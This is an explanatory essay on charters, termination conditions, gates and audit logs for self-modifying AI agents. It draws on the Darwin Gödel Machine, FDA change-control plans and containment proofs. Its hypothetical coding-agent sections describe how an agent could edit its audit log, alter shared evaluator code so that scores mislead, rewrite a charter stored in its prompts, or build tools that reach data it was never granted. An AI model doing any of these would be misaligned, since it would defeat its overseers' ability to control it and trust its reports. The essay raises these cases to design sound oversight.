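# Charters, termination conditions and audits for self-modifying AI systems

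## Self-modifying AI systems and the means proposed to bound them

A self-modifying AI system changes, through its own operation, the parts that determine its later behavior. A coding agent that rewrites its standing instructions and then works from the new ones is self-modifying, while a chatbot that keeps nothing from its exchanges is not. Researchers have built such agents on a small scale, and AI companies now have their models do much of the work of building the next models. Proposed ways to limit these systems include a written charter of the changes a system may make, conditions set in advance for when it must stop, technical confinement, and logs that auditors can check.

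A system can most easily change its harness, the software around a language model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and control flow. The harness is ordinary text and code, so a model that can write code can rewrite it, and a person can read the changes afterwards. Changing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, takes training, and nobody can read a change to billions of numbers the way a programmer reads an edit to code. A system can also shape its successor without changing itself. If it writes the training code and runs the experiments for the next model, its decisions affect that model, even though the two may share neither harness nor weights.

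Self-modification is a broader notion than recursive self-improvement, the more common phrase in public debate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines recursive self-improvement as a loop in which a system makes itself meaningfully more capable, then uses the improved version to make further improvements. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* defines it as a system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help. A system that makes itself slightly worse meets neither definition, but it is still self-modifying.

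"Bounded" can also refer to a limit on capability. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, cites an impossibility result by Zenil, which holds that a language model that trains on its own output cannot improve without limit unless it keeps receiving fresh signal from outside or gains a symbolic component that current systems lack. This result does not help an operator keep an agent out of the payroll database.

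### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that repeatedly edits its own Python code and keeps the versions that still work. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Zhang and colleagues used tests instead of proofs.

The run starts with one agent, a language model with frozen weights and two tools. One tool runs shell commands, and the other views and overwrites files. An outer program then repeats a loop of propose, run, evaluate and keep.

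To get a proposal, the outer program first picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It draws at random, with weights

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of benchmark tasks the agent solved and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no working children gets a weight of 0.5. After nine working children its weight is down to 0.05, about level with an untried agent that solves only a fifth of its tasks. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed, and writes up one general improvement as if it were filing a bug report. It also sees the hidden tests for that task, which could in principle leak answers into the child. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and the code changes by hand and found no sign of this.

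The parent agent then treats the bug report as an ordinary coding task, except that the code is its own. It works in a sandbox, an isolated environment, under a strict time limit, and produces a child agent.

The child attempts 10 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. If it shows that it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the strongest performers get a further 140. The child joins the archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase, even if it does not outperform its parent.

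After 80 rounds of this, which took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These scores are no longer remarkable, since Anthropic reports that newer models have saturated SWE-bench. The gains came from changes a competent engineer might make, such as editing files by string replacement instead of overwriting them whole, trying a task several times, and having another model pick the best attempt.

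The lax rule for keeping child agents mattered. A variant that kept only its latest working version reached 23% on SWE-bench, and one that always built on its best agent so far reached 39.7%. Two versions in the final agent's lineage, at iterations 4 and 56, scored below their parents. A stricter rule for accepting changes would have been easier to defend but would probably have produced a worse agent. However, repeat runs, which would show how much of the gap in scores is luck, appear only for Polyglot.

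Zhang and colleagues prevented the agent from altering the outer program that picks parents and maintains the archive, kept a lineage of code changes in the archive, and had people watch the run. They report no harmful behaviour. However, their ethics statement puts the scope of self-improvement at the agent's own code "and evaluation harnesses", and the evaluator is the part one would most want to stop the agent from changing. This may just be loose drafting, since the pseudocode has the outer program do the evaluating, but the same wording in a charter would allow the agent to modify its own evaluator.

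Self-modifying AI systems do not need a fixed outer program. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes in its review of the field that two systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, make the modification procedure itself editable. A third, Live-SWE-Agent, rewrites its tools while working on a job, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

### AI systems that build their successors

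The Darwin Gödel Machine did not change its model's weights. Inside AI companies, the weights change with every new model, and AI systems now do a large part of the work leading up to that change, though it is hard to tell from outside how large. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, an October paper for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that several frontier laboratories report that AI generates most of their new code. They add that no system disclosed so far sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They also found no systematic reporting on how much research AI does, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas.

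Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, though it warns that lines of code measure quantity better than quality. It also tests how much each new model can speed up a small training program, with the goal and the correctness checks fixed in advance. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. The company still sees large gaps between Claude and skilled people when nobody has fixed the goal. In its most ambitious demonstration, Claude agents designed every experiment in a safety project and recovered 97% of a performance gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to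 production-scale models.

In September 2026 Anthropic added an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy with no human in the loop). At AL4, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading" the work, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5.

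Anthropic used its own models to do the rating. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, had Claude investigate how staff and AI had carried them out, and had a separate Claude model assign the levels. The 26% figure could still be right, but a bias shared by Claude models would affect it.

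METR, an outside non-profit that tests AI systems, then worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and estimated that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but calls that share highly uncertain. The calculation used Anthropic's own benchmark index, and Anthropic had the right to redact. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR thought most useful for supporting its conclusions, and that METR told readers they would have to trust its judgement more than usual.

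METR and Anthropic agree that people still direct the work. Human attention is becoming scarce, however. An internal Anthropic study covered in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* found that agents' working hours passed those of humans in March 2026, and that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. A safeguard that requires a person to approve every change would make agents wait longer.

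### Early proposals for a bound

I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore build a better machine, which could build a better one still, resulting in what Good called an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*). He added the condition that the machine had to be docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed two controls that do not rely on the machine's docility. Boxing runs the system on isolated hardware with few and narrow channels to the outside. Tripwires are tests that shut the system down if they detect signs of dangerous activity. Bostrom recommended such controls only as a supplement to getting the system's goals right.

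In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) set out bounds for a system they were building. The system grows from a small seed of hand-written code and reprograms itself as it learns; a prototype learned real-time dialogue by observing it. Three things bound the system: its mission, which includes constraints as well as goals; its finite computing power, time and knowledge; and its architecture, some parts of which must stay closed to its own rewriting. Their example of a closed part is the management of motivations, since a system that could rewrite its motivations might escape the designers' constraints. Their scheme has no obvious place for an off switch, because they define autonomy to exclude direct control by an outside operator. The system takes instructions, but weighs them against what it already knows.

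### A coding agent under five clauses

Take a company that runs a coding agent on its own software. By day the agent fixes bugs. Every night it revises its own harness, under five clauses that the company has written:

1. It may change its prompts and tools.
2. It may not change its evaluator, its log or its budget.
3. Every change must pass a gate.
4. No change may move measured behaviour by more than 2 points.
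5. It stops after 50 changes, after spending $10,000, or when improvement ends.

Together these form a charter, a written statement in which the operators set what the system may change, by what procedure and within what limits. The evaluator, log and budget are the protected core, the parts that the charter forbids the system to change. Clause 5 contains three termination conditions, stated tests that, once met, require the system or its self-modification to stop. The clause doesn't specify which of the two must stop, so the agent could go on fixing bugs by day with a frozen harness. For frontier research, the Institute for Security and Technology sees no consensus even on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause.

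The gate is the check that a proposed change must pass before it takes effect. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the gate checked only that the child compiled and could still edit code. This company's gate has to apply clauses 1, 2 and 4, so it needs a charter precise enough to apply and, for clause 4, scores from the evaluator. Clause 5 requires a count of changes from the log, a record of spending from the budget and a series of scores from the evaluator. Everything else in the charter therefore depends on clause 2, because an agent that could edit its log could record its fiftieth change as its thirtieth.

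Clause 2 has force only if it is backed by containment, which means technical limits on what the system can reach, enforced by something the system cannot alter. For example, the company might keep the log on a server where the agent can add lines but not delete them.

That log is an audit log if it records changes and actions so that others can check them later. It should cover failures as well as successes. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive kept only the children that could still edit code, about half of those the run produced, so anyone reading only the archive would miss the rest. An auditor is the person, organisation or model that examines changes or logs for breaches of the charter. Auditors can catch breaches that the gate let through, but they depend on the same log. If an auditor finds a breach in change 12 after change 30, the finding is worth little unless the operators can halt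 the agent and restore version 11.

Anthropic's internal monitoring is an example of gating and auditing at scale. Mint reports, citing the company, that about 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and that an automated monitor checked every action before execution. The monitor gates the agents' actions, not changes to the agents themselves. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or over 21,000. The block rate does not measure how many actions the monitor wrongly allowed. A second system audits transcripts, flagging roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

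The Darwin Gödel Machine also gives a rough idea of how much improvement the five clauses would prevent. On a suite of 60 tasks, each task is worth 1.7 points, so clause 4 would allow a change that gains or loses one task but forbid one that gains or loses two. If the suite measures coding skill, the clause would therefore limit how much a change can improve that skill. At an average of $275 an iteration, the $10,000 limit would have ended the SWE-bench run at around iteration 36. The limit of 50 changes would also have ended it before the dip at iteration 56 that led to the best agent. "When improvement ends" is the vaguest of the three conditions. If the company took it to mean the first child that scores below its parent, the run would have ended by iteration 4.

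## What a charter of permitted changes must say

The nightly coding agent's five clauses limit it in four ways. Clause 1 lists the permitted changes. Clause 2 is an invariant, a condition that must hold before and after every change. It requires the evaluator, log and budget to stay as they were. Clause 3 sets a procedure. Clause 4 sets a ceiling on how far a change can move behaviour, and clause 5 includes a ceiling on spending. A charter needs all four kinds of limit because each allows some changes that another would stop.

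### Lists, invariants, procedures and ceilings

A list is the easiest clause to apply, since a reviewer only has to check which file a change touched. But the location of a change is a poor guide to its effect. Clause 1 equally permits the agent to fix a typo in a prompt and to add the line "skip the slow tests when the queue is long". A list also needs a rule for whatever it leaves out. Clause 1 doesn't contain the word "only", so a generous reader could conclude that the agent may change anything clause 2 doesn't forbid.

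Invariants come closer to what the operators care about. "Every fix passes the full test suite before it merges" would rule out the instruction to skip tests, wherever the agent wrote it. However, an invariant covers only what somebody thought to write down. The agent could pass every test and still start producing code that nobody can maintain. Some invariants are also hard to check. The company can show that a file hasn't changed by comparing two copies, but to show that no future fix will skip a test, it needs an argument about runs that haven't happened yet.

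A procedure covers changes that nobody foresaw, which lists and invariants don't do well, because it can require every change to pass a test, get a second opinion and leave a record. But a bad change can go through every step. The protection from clause 3 depends on what the gate tests and who approves, and a reviewer who approves forty changes a week may stop reading them.

Ceilings work even when nobody understands the change. An agent with a $10,000 limit can't spend more than that, even if it is wrong about what it is buying. But the limit allows a harmful use of $5 as well as a harmless one. For an agent that writes its own tools, a ceiling on authority matters more than one on money. If the agent writes a tool that can use any password stored on the machine, it can then reach the payroll database, and none of the five clauses clearly forbids this.

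Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, say that as authority passes from a person to an agent and on to its sub-agents, it should be able to shrink at each step but never grow. A similar rule for the coding agent would be that no tool it writes may reach anything the approved agent could not. The review, which draws on 89 sources, names "aggregation bounds", limits on what separately permitted actions may add up to, as one of the main open gaps. Clause 4 also has this gap, since it limits each change but not the combined effect of fifty changes.

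### What counts as a change

These clauses can work only if someone can tell when the agent has changed. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) sorts the changeable parts of a long-running agent into five layers. Pretraining produces the base model. Post-training alignment then shapes how the model behaves and what it refuses. Self-narrative covers role prompts and the files that describe the agent's character. Memory covers what the agent stores between sessions and how it decides what to store. Weight-level adaptation is any further training that the agent's own behaviour influences.

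Tallam then gives each layer a "governance load", a score for how hard it is to oversee:

g = μc(1 − r)/(o + ε)

Here μ is how often the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects later behaviour, r is how easily someone can reverse a change, and o is how easily someone can observe one. All four range from 0 to 1. The small constant ε, set at 0.05, keeps the score from growing without limit when o is close to 0.

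| Layer | g (load) | μ (rate) | c (influence) | r (reversibility) | o (observability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Memory | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Post-training alignment | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Pretraining | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Self-narrative | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The load for memory is (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.65) / 0.60 = 0.61, and the load for weights is (0.20 × 1.00 × 0.90) / 0.20 = 0.90. Weights change less than a third as often as memory, but their load is higher because people can barely see the changes and, on these figures, can barely undo them.

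Tallam chose the inputs for illustration, did not measure them, and describes the scheme as "a conceptual instrument, not a calibrated benchmark". The ranking depends on these inputs. Weights get a reversibility of 0.10, yet an operator who kept a copy of the old weights can reload it, and Tallam lists such checkpoints among the ways to govern that layer. If reversibility is set to 0.90 instead, the load for weights drops to 0.10 and memory becomes the hardest layer by far. The score of 0.02 for self-narrative looks too low, since restoring an old self-description in Tallam's experiment did not restore the old behaviour. A drafter therefore shouldn't take thresholds from this table, but the four inputs are still worth considering for anything a charter lets a system change.

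The layers also leave out much of what the coding agent edits, including its tools and control flow. In Tallam's notation, the operator M represents the software around the agent (the scaffold, memory system and review loop). M turns the agent's state at one step into its state at the next, and M stays the same from step to step. But an agent that rewrites its own harness is changing M, which is how the Darwin Gödel Machine got its gains.

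Tallam's advice to separate authorisation to act from authorisation to become is more useful for a drafter. Authorisation to act covers what the agent may do to the outside world, such as opening a file or sending a payment. Authorisation to become covers which internal changes it may make, how fast, and under what review. Tallam argues that existing controls usually deal only with acting. The two are easy to confuse with a coding agent, because it changes itself by writing to files. If the company's access settings let the agent write to the folder that holds its tools, the company has already authorised it to change itself, whether or not anyone consulted the charter.

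### Four hard cases for the coding agent

Clause 1, on prompts and tools, and clause 2, on the protected core, both look clear until the agent does something ordinary.

While fixing a bug, an agent might save a note to its memory saying "the payments team prefers small fixes without new tests". The harness will load the note into the model's input the next day, alongside the prompts, and the model may well follow it, even though it isn't a prompt in the usual sense. If notes count as prompts, each one must pass the gate, and at ten notes a day the agent reaches its limit of 50 changes within a week. Otherwise, the agent can give itself new instructions every hour without review.

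Tallam points out that a reviewer can see what an agent stored without knowing how much it will influence later decisions, so reading the notes is not enough. A workable compromise is to let the agent take notes freely during the day and treat the day's notes as a single change at night. The gate would run the evaluator on the agent with and without the notes, and keep them only if the difference stayed within what clause 4 allows. This would catch a bad note only if it affected the agent's behavior on the evaluator's tasks.

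Installing a package can bring in code that nobody at the company has read. Suppose the agent writes a tool that reads spreadsheets and installs a library the tool needs. The agent's own edit is one line, but the library could add thousands, as well as further libraries that it depends on, and all of this code runs with the tool's permissions. Clause 1 arguably covers the library as part of a tool. But the library's publisher may release a new version next week, and if the agent's machine installs updates automatically, the tool will then run code the company hasn't approved. This is one of the easier gaps to close. The charter can restrict the agent to an approved list of packages at fixed versions and count every new version as a new change.

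Next, the agent finds that another company's model is cheaper and edits the setting that names the model provider. The prompts and tools stay the same, but every weight is different. This one-line edit has replaced pretraining and post-training, the two layers that are nearly fixed in Tallam's table. If clause 1 contained the word "only", it would forbid the switch. That seems right, because the evaluator's measurements of the old model are weak evidence about the new one.

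A provider can also change a model without changing its name. The agent then behaves differently without having done anything that a charter could forbid. Tallam had a similar problem when comparing agents' answers with an OpenAI model that turns text into numbers. OpenAI offered no dated version of the model, so Tallam archived the numbers. A company whose evaluator relies on an outside model faces the same problem, and clause 2 doesn't address this because it restricts the agent, not the supplier.

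The last case is the most serious. The agent's tools and its evaluator both import a file of helper functions, one of which turns test results into a percentage. The agent notices that this function rounds badly and fixes it in good faith. Clause 1 allows this edit because the file is tool code. The evaluator's own file is unchanged, but all the scores change. A deliberately misleading edit to the same function could make every future version look like an improvement.

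So "evaluator" in clause 2 has to mean everything the score depends on, not just one file. That includes imported files, test data, packages and any model that does the grading. Clauses 1 and 2 then overlap, so the charter needs a sentence giving clause 2 priority. Better still, the company can give the evaluator its own copy of everything it uses, so that scoring uses nothing the agent may edit.

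The five clauses also don't protect the charter itself. The company might naturally keep the charter in the agent's standing instructions. Those are prompts, and clause 1 lets the agent change its prompts, so the agent could change the charter.

### A protocol that revised its own rules once

Few researchers have run a system under a charter that combines all four kinds of clause. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) describes a very small test of such a charter at the AI lab of the bank Grupo Santander. Six decision modules, three running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three on GPT-4, judged six proposals for Byzantine consensus, a way for a group of computers to agree even when some of them fail or send false messages. Each module applied its own criterion, such as simplicity, proof quality or cost. The researchers studied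 the rule for combining the six modules' judgements.

When any module could veto a proposal, the group accepted none of the six. When the rule averaged the modules' scores and accepted anything at 0.6 or above, it accepted all six. The researchers then asked the modules to design a rule in between. Their rule rejected a proposal if another one was at least as high on every score and higher on at least one. It also rejected a proposal if any module scored it too far below that module's favourite. The rest went through a limited number of voting rounds with falling thresholds, and a proposal could pass only after the modules had settled every concrete technical objection. This rule accepted two proposals.

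The modules could then revise their rule once, under what amounts to a charter. They changed numbers such as the voting thresholds but kept the rule's structure. The revision had to preserve four invariants: the rule could accept only proposals that met fixed technical requirements, every decision had to leave a full record, every run had to end, and every change had to be reversible. The procedure required checks on the invariants, written documentation and approval from at least four of the six modules. A cap limited the number of voting rounds. Five modules approved the revision, and the new rule accepted three proposals, compared with two under the old one.

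That increase is weak evidence of improvement, since looser thresholds tend to accept more and plain averaging accepted everything. The researchers had no independent measure of which proposals deserved acceptance, so we can't tell whether the third was a good decision. The trial also did little to test the invariants. All six proposals had met the technical requirements before the experiment began, so no version of the rule could have broken the ban on accepting a proposal that failed them. The researchers checked the invariants by inspection and did not test whether a module could game the process. The voters were also the modules whose judgements the rule combines, and an agent that supplied its own reviewers under clause 3 would raise the same worry.

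A single revision also provides little statistical evidence. One clean trial is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate as high as 95%. If the coding agent made all 50 of its permitted changes without a breach, the upper limit would fall to about 6% per change, assuming that the changes are independent and equally risky, which they probably aren't. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz justifiably claim only that someone can build a system that revises its rules under a charter, and that current models can carry out one such revision. They ask readers to treat the system as experimental and not as ready for use in a bank.

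### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has far more practice with charters than anyone in AI research. A manufacturer normally needs new FDA authorisation for a change that could significantly affect how safe or effective a medical device is. That rule suits a hip implant better than software that its maker wants to retrain every few months. So in 2019 the agency proposed letting manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the device, and in December 2022 Congress wrote such plans into law as an option. If the FDA authorises the device and its plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each one.

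The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) details what a plan for AI software should contain. The agency issued the current edition (2025) under the same title on 18 August 2025 (Yoo, 2025), and it keeps the same three parts. The recommendations cover both updates that people carry out by hand and "continuous learning", where the software automatically installs changes to its own model. A device that learns this way is a self-modifying system in a narrow sense.

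The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the manufacturer expects from the changed device. The FDA wants this list to be short. Its draft for all medical devices, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), parallels the AI guidance, and the law firm King & Spalding quotes the agency's view that a plan should contain "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated".

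For every change on the list, the modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update, with pass marks fixed in advance. The FDA also expects the test data to be independent of the training data, and generally to come from different sites. The Darwin Gödel Machine did not meet this standard, because the model that proposed its changes had access to the hidden tests.

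The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol deals with the risks. In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a January 2025 webinar, agency staff said the assessment should cover each modification separately and all of them together. The coding agent's charter has no such assessment and needs one. Before the agent starts, somebody should have to write down what could go wrong if it rewrote its prompts and its tools in the same week.

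Suppose a manufacturer sells software that flags possible pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its plan allows retraining on images from new scanner models if the retrained version catches at least 90% of cases in an independent test. Before each update, the manufacturer checks that the description includes the change, and that the change was made by the methods in the protocol and meets its performance standard. If the retrained version catches 91% of cases, it passes, and the manufacturer documents the change and installs it. If it catches 88%, it fails, and the manufacturer would probably need a new application before releasing it. The plan doesn't allow the manufacturer to make the software flag tuberculosis as well, because the description doesn't include that change.

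Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the August 2025 edition includes a flowchart for this decision. The manufacturer works through it alone. The FDA reviews the plan in advance but doesn't check each update as it happens, so much depends on the manufacturer's records and quality controls. For the most tightly regulated devices, the law requires the FDA to refuse a plan if the manufacturer's quality system falls short.

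Breaking the plan has legal consequences that breaking a company's private charter does not. According to FDA's 2024 text, a departure from an authorised plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to ship and allows the agency to seek seizure or an injunction. A manufacturer that can't follow its plan, for example because retraining failed, is also departing from it, but one that decides not to make a planned change isn't.

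The FDA's rules also address a gap in the coding agent's charter, which leaves the charter itself open to editing. Changing an authorised plan generally requires a new application, because the FDA treats a new plan as a significant change to the device. The plan applies only to the version of the device with which the FDA authorised it, so a manufacturer that makes another significant change has to establish the plan again. The coding agent's charter could adopt similar rules. Only the operators could amend the charter, and any major change from outside, such as a new model, would suspend the agent's permission to modify itself until the operators approved it again.

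Many devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. If that older device has changed under a plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version from before those changes. A changed version can be used for the comparison only after the FDA has reviewed it in a later submission. Without this rule, unreviewed changes could carry over from each device to the next.

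The FDA recommends that manufacturers' labels disclose the plan and describe the updates made under it. It also recommends that public summaries include the planned changes, the tests and the pass marks, but not trade secrets. Few users of a coding agent get that much information about how it may change.

Caption Guidance is an early example of a device with such a plan. It is heart-ultrasound software that guides the person holding the probe until the image is good enough. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, before Congress had legislated on such plans. The software has one task, and a cardiologist can judge from the image whether it succeeded. The FDA reported in 2024 that most of the submissions with plans it had reviewed were for devices that use machine learning.

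### The European rule

The EU AI Act contains a shorter version of the same idea. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk AI system that has passed its conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, must be assessed again after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning once they are on the market, changes do not count as substantial if the provider had already determined them at the time of the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.

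The documentation must describe the planned changes in detail, along with the technical means of keeping the system compliant. These requirements roughly correspond to the FDA's description of modifications and modification protocol. Article 43(4) doesn't require a separate assessment of what the changes might do in combination.

The two regimes also differ in who reviews the plan. In the United States, the FDA reviews it before the device goes on sale. In the EU, providers of many kinds of high-risk system carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so no outsider has to approve the list of planned changes to those systems beforehand. A provider could therefore write a very broad list and rely on it until a regulator objected. The Act does set one limit, because its definition of a substantial modification also covers unplanned changes to the purpose for which the system was assessed.

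Neither regime covers the nightly coding agent. It isn't a medical device, and fixing bugs in a company's own software does not appear to be a use that the AI Act treats as high-risk. The charter would bind the agent only as far as the company chose to enforce it.

### Why a general agent is harder to charter

Regulators have chartered changes to weights, which Tallam ranks as the hardest layer to govern, without trying to inspect the weights. A plan for the pneumonia software fixes the data, the training method and the score that the updated model must reach. It doesn't list the new weights, which nobody could know in advance. Tallam recommends a similar approach for layers that people can't read, using outside tests of behaviour.

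This works because the device has a fixed purpose. The manufacturer knows what to measure and, for pneumonia, can test the device on X-rays with known answers. The plan covers only that purpose, so the manufacturer has to go back to the regulator for a new use. "Help with software" is too broad to set such a limit. A coding agent might write a database query one day and reconfigure a server the next, and a test suite can sample only a little of what it may do. If its score holds steady on 60 tasks, the company has evidence only about those tasks and similar ones.

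Self-modifying agents also differ from diagnostic software in reach. Retrained pneumonia software still takes in an image and puts out a finding, so the worst it can do is be wrong about pneumonia. When an agent writes itself a new tool, the range of mistakes it can make can grow along with its abilities, so its charter needs a ceiling on its authority. A device with a single output mostly doesn't need one.

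The manufacturer of a device also chooses the changes, usually months ahead. A self-modifying agent is useful largely because it finds changes that nobody chose. Before the Darwin Gödel Machine ran, its designers could not have confidently listed string replacement and repeated attempts as planned modifications, and the FDA's preference for a few specific changes would have excluded both. A drafter can partly solve this problem by describing a component's job instead of the edit. The charter might let the agent rewrite its file-editing tool in any way, so long as the tool still takes a file and an instruction, touches no other file, and passes a fixed set of tests. But the agent could then no longer invent a component with a new job, and some of the best improvements may be of that kind.

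The easier course is to make the agent less general. The company doesn't need a charter for everything its model could do, only for an agent that fixes bugs in one codebase, with access to that codebase and nothing else. For that job, a tighter version of clauses 1 and 2 might read:

1. The agent may change only its prompts and tools. Tools may use only approved packages at approved versions, and may reach nothing that the approved agent could not reach. Notes saved during the day count together as one change and must pass the gate that night.
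2. The agent may not change its underlying model, its evaluator, its log, its budget or this charter, or anything on which these depend. Where clauses 1 and 2 conflict, clause 2 applies.

This settles the four hard cases, at least for the agent's own actions. It would not stop a provider from altering a model without changing its name, which is a matter for the company's contract with the provider. Applying "anything on which these depend" is also laborious, because someone at the company has to trace what the evaluator imports and could easily miss a file in a large codebase.

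## Whether a change can be proved compliant before it is made

The tightened clause 1 forbids the coding agent from writing a tool that can reach anything the approved agent could not. When the agent proposes a tool, the gate can run it on a few hundred inputs and record which files it opens, but the tool may still open the payroll database on the next run. A proof would cover every run, but computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no general method can settle questions like this for every program. Some researchers conclude from this that nobody can contain a sufficiently advanced AI system. The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion needs several further premises.

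### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no method can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose someone had written such a checker, H. One could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text. D then runs forever if H predicts stopping, and stops if H predicts running forever. When D is given its own text, H's prediction about D is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

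This result, the undecidability of the halting problem, carries over to charters. Suppose a checker could tell, for every possible tool, whether the tool will ever write to the audit log. For any program P, we could build a tool that first runs P in a sealed-off part of memory and then writes to the log. The tool writes to the log if and only if P stops, so the checker would also tell us whether P stops. No program can determine that for every P, so the checker can't exist. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) sketches a similar reduction for a verifier that receives the code of an AI model and the code of a judge that labels the model's outputs as aligned or misaligned.

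Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953. Rice's theorem states that if some programs have a property in their behaviour and others lack it, no checker can decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's description. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether a program has at most 100 states, which can be checked by counting.

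The theorem therefore does not apply to comparing two copies of the evaluator's file, but it does apply to proving that the edited agent will never change the evaluator. A company that wants a guarantee about the agent's behaviour may end up checking only whether the file's text has changed.

### The containment theorem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to a machine far more intelligent than any human. It defines containment as a control strategy that stops the machine from acting when there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a function, Harm(R, D), that correctly decides whether any program R will harm humans when run on any input D. The proof that no such function exists uses a program that runs an arbitrary Turing machine and then carries out an instruction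 called HarmHumans(), so the program does harm exactly when the Turing machine halts.

This shows only that no checker works for every program. To extend the result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, that its input could include any program's input, and that it could harm humans in at least one way. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem.

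Their proof depends on defining containment so that the strategy must let through everything harmless. Under this definition, a strategy that blocked every action would prevent all harm but would not count as containment. They also claim that a harm checker would have to simulate the program it checks. The proof doesn't depend on this claim, which isn't true in general. If a program has no instruction for sending messages and no way to gain one, a checker can establish without running the program that it will never send a message.

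Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk objected in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers study particular programs. They pointed out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. They added that designers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines.

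Alfonseca and colleagues had rejected this route, arguing that formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check software, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for train scheduling, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change couldn't do its job under such restrictions. That conclusion seems hasty, because a program can search for new drugs without being able to open a network connection. The coding agent is a harder case for CSER because it writes and runs new code all day, but the company can limit which code the agent may install as a tool.

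Alfonseca and colleagues draw a comparison with busy beavers. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that leaves the most symbols on its tape before it stops. No algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size, and in 2021 nobody had settled the question even for machines with five states. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, did so with a computer-checked proof. The general theorem did not rule out a proof for this one size, though the work took years and the programs were far smaller than any tool a coding agent would write.

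### Refusing whatever nobody can prove

A gate can accept only the changes it can prove compliant, so it doesn't have to judge every change correctly. Such a gate is sound, because it never approves a breach, and incomplete, because it rejects some compliant changes. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate checks are possible, but expect a small error rate even in the best case. Any errors a sound gate makes are rejections of compliant changes.

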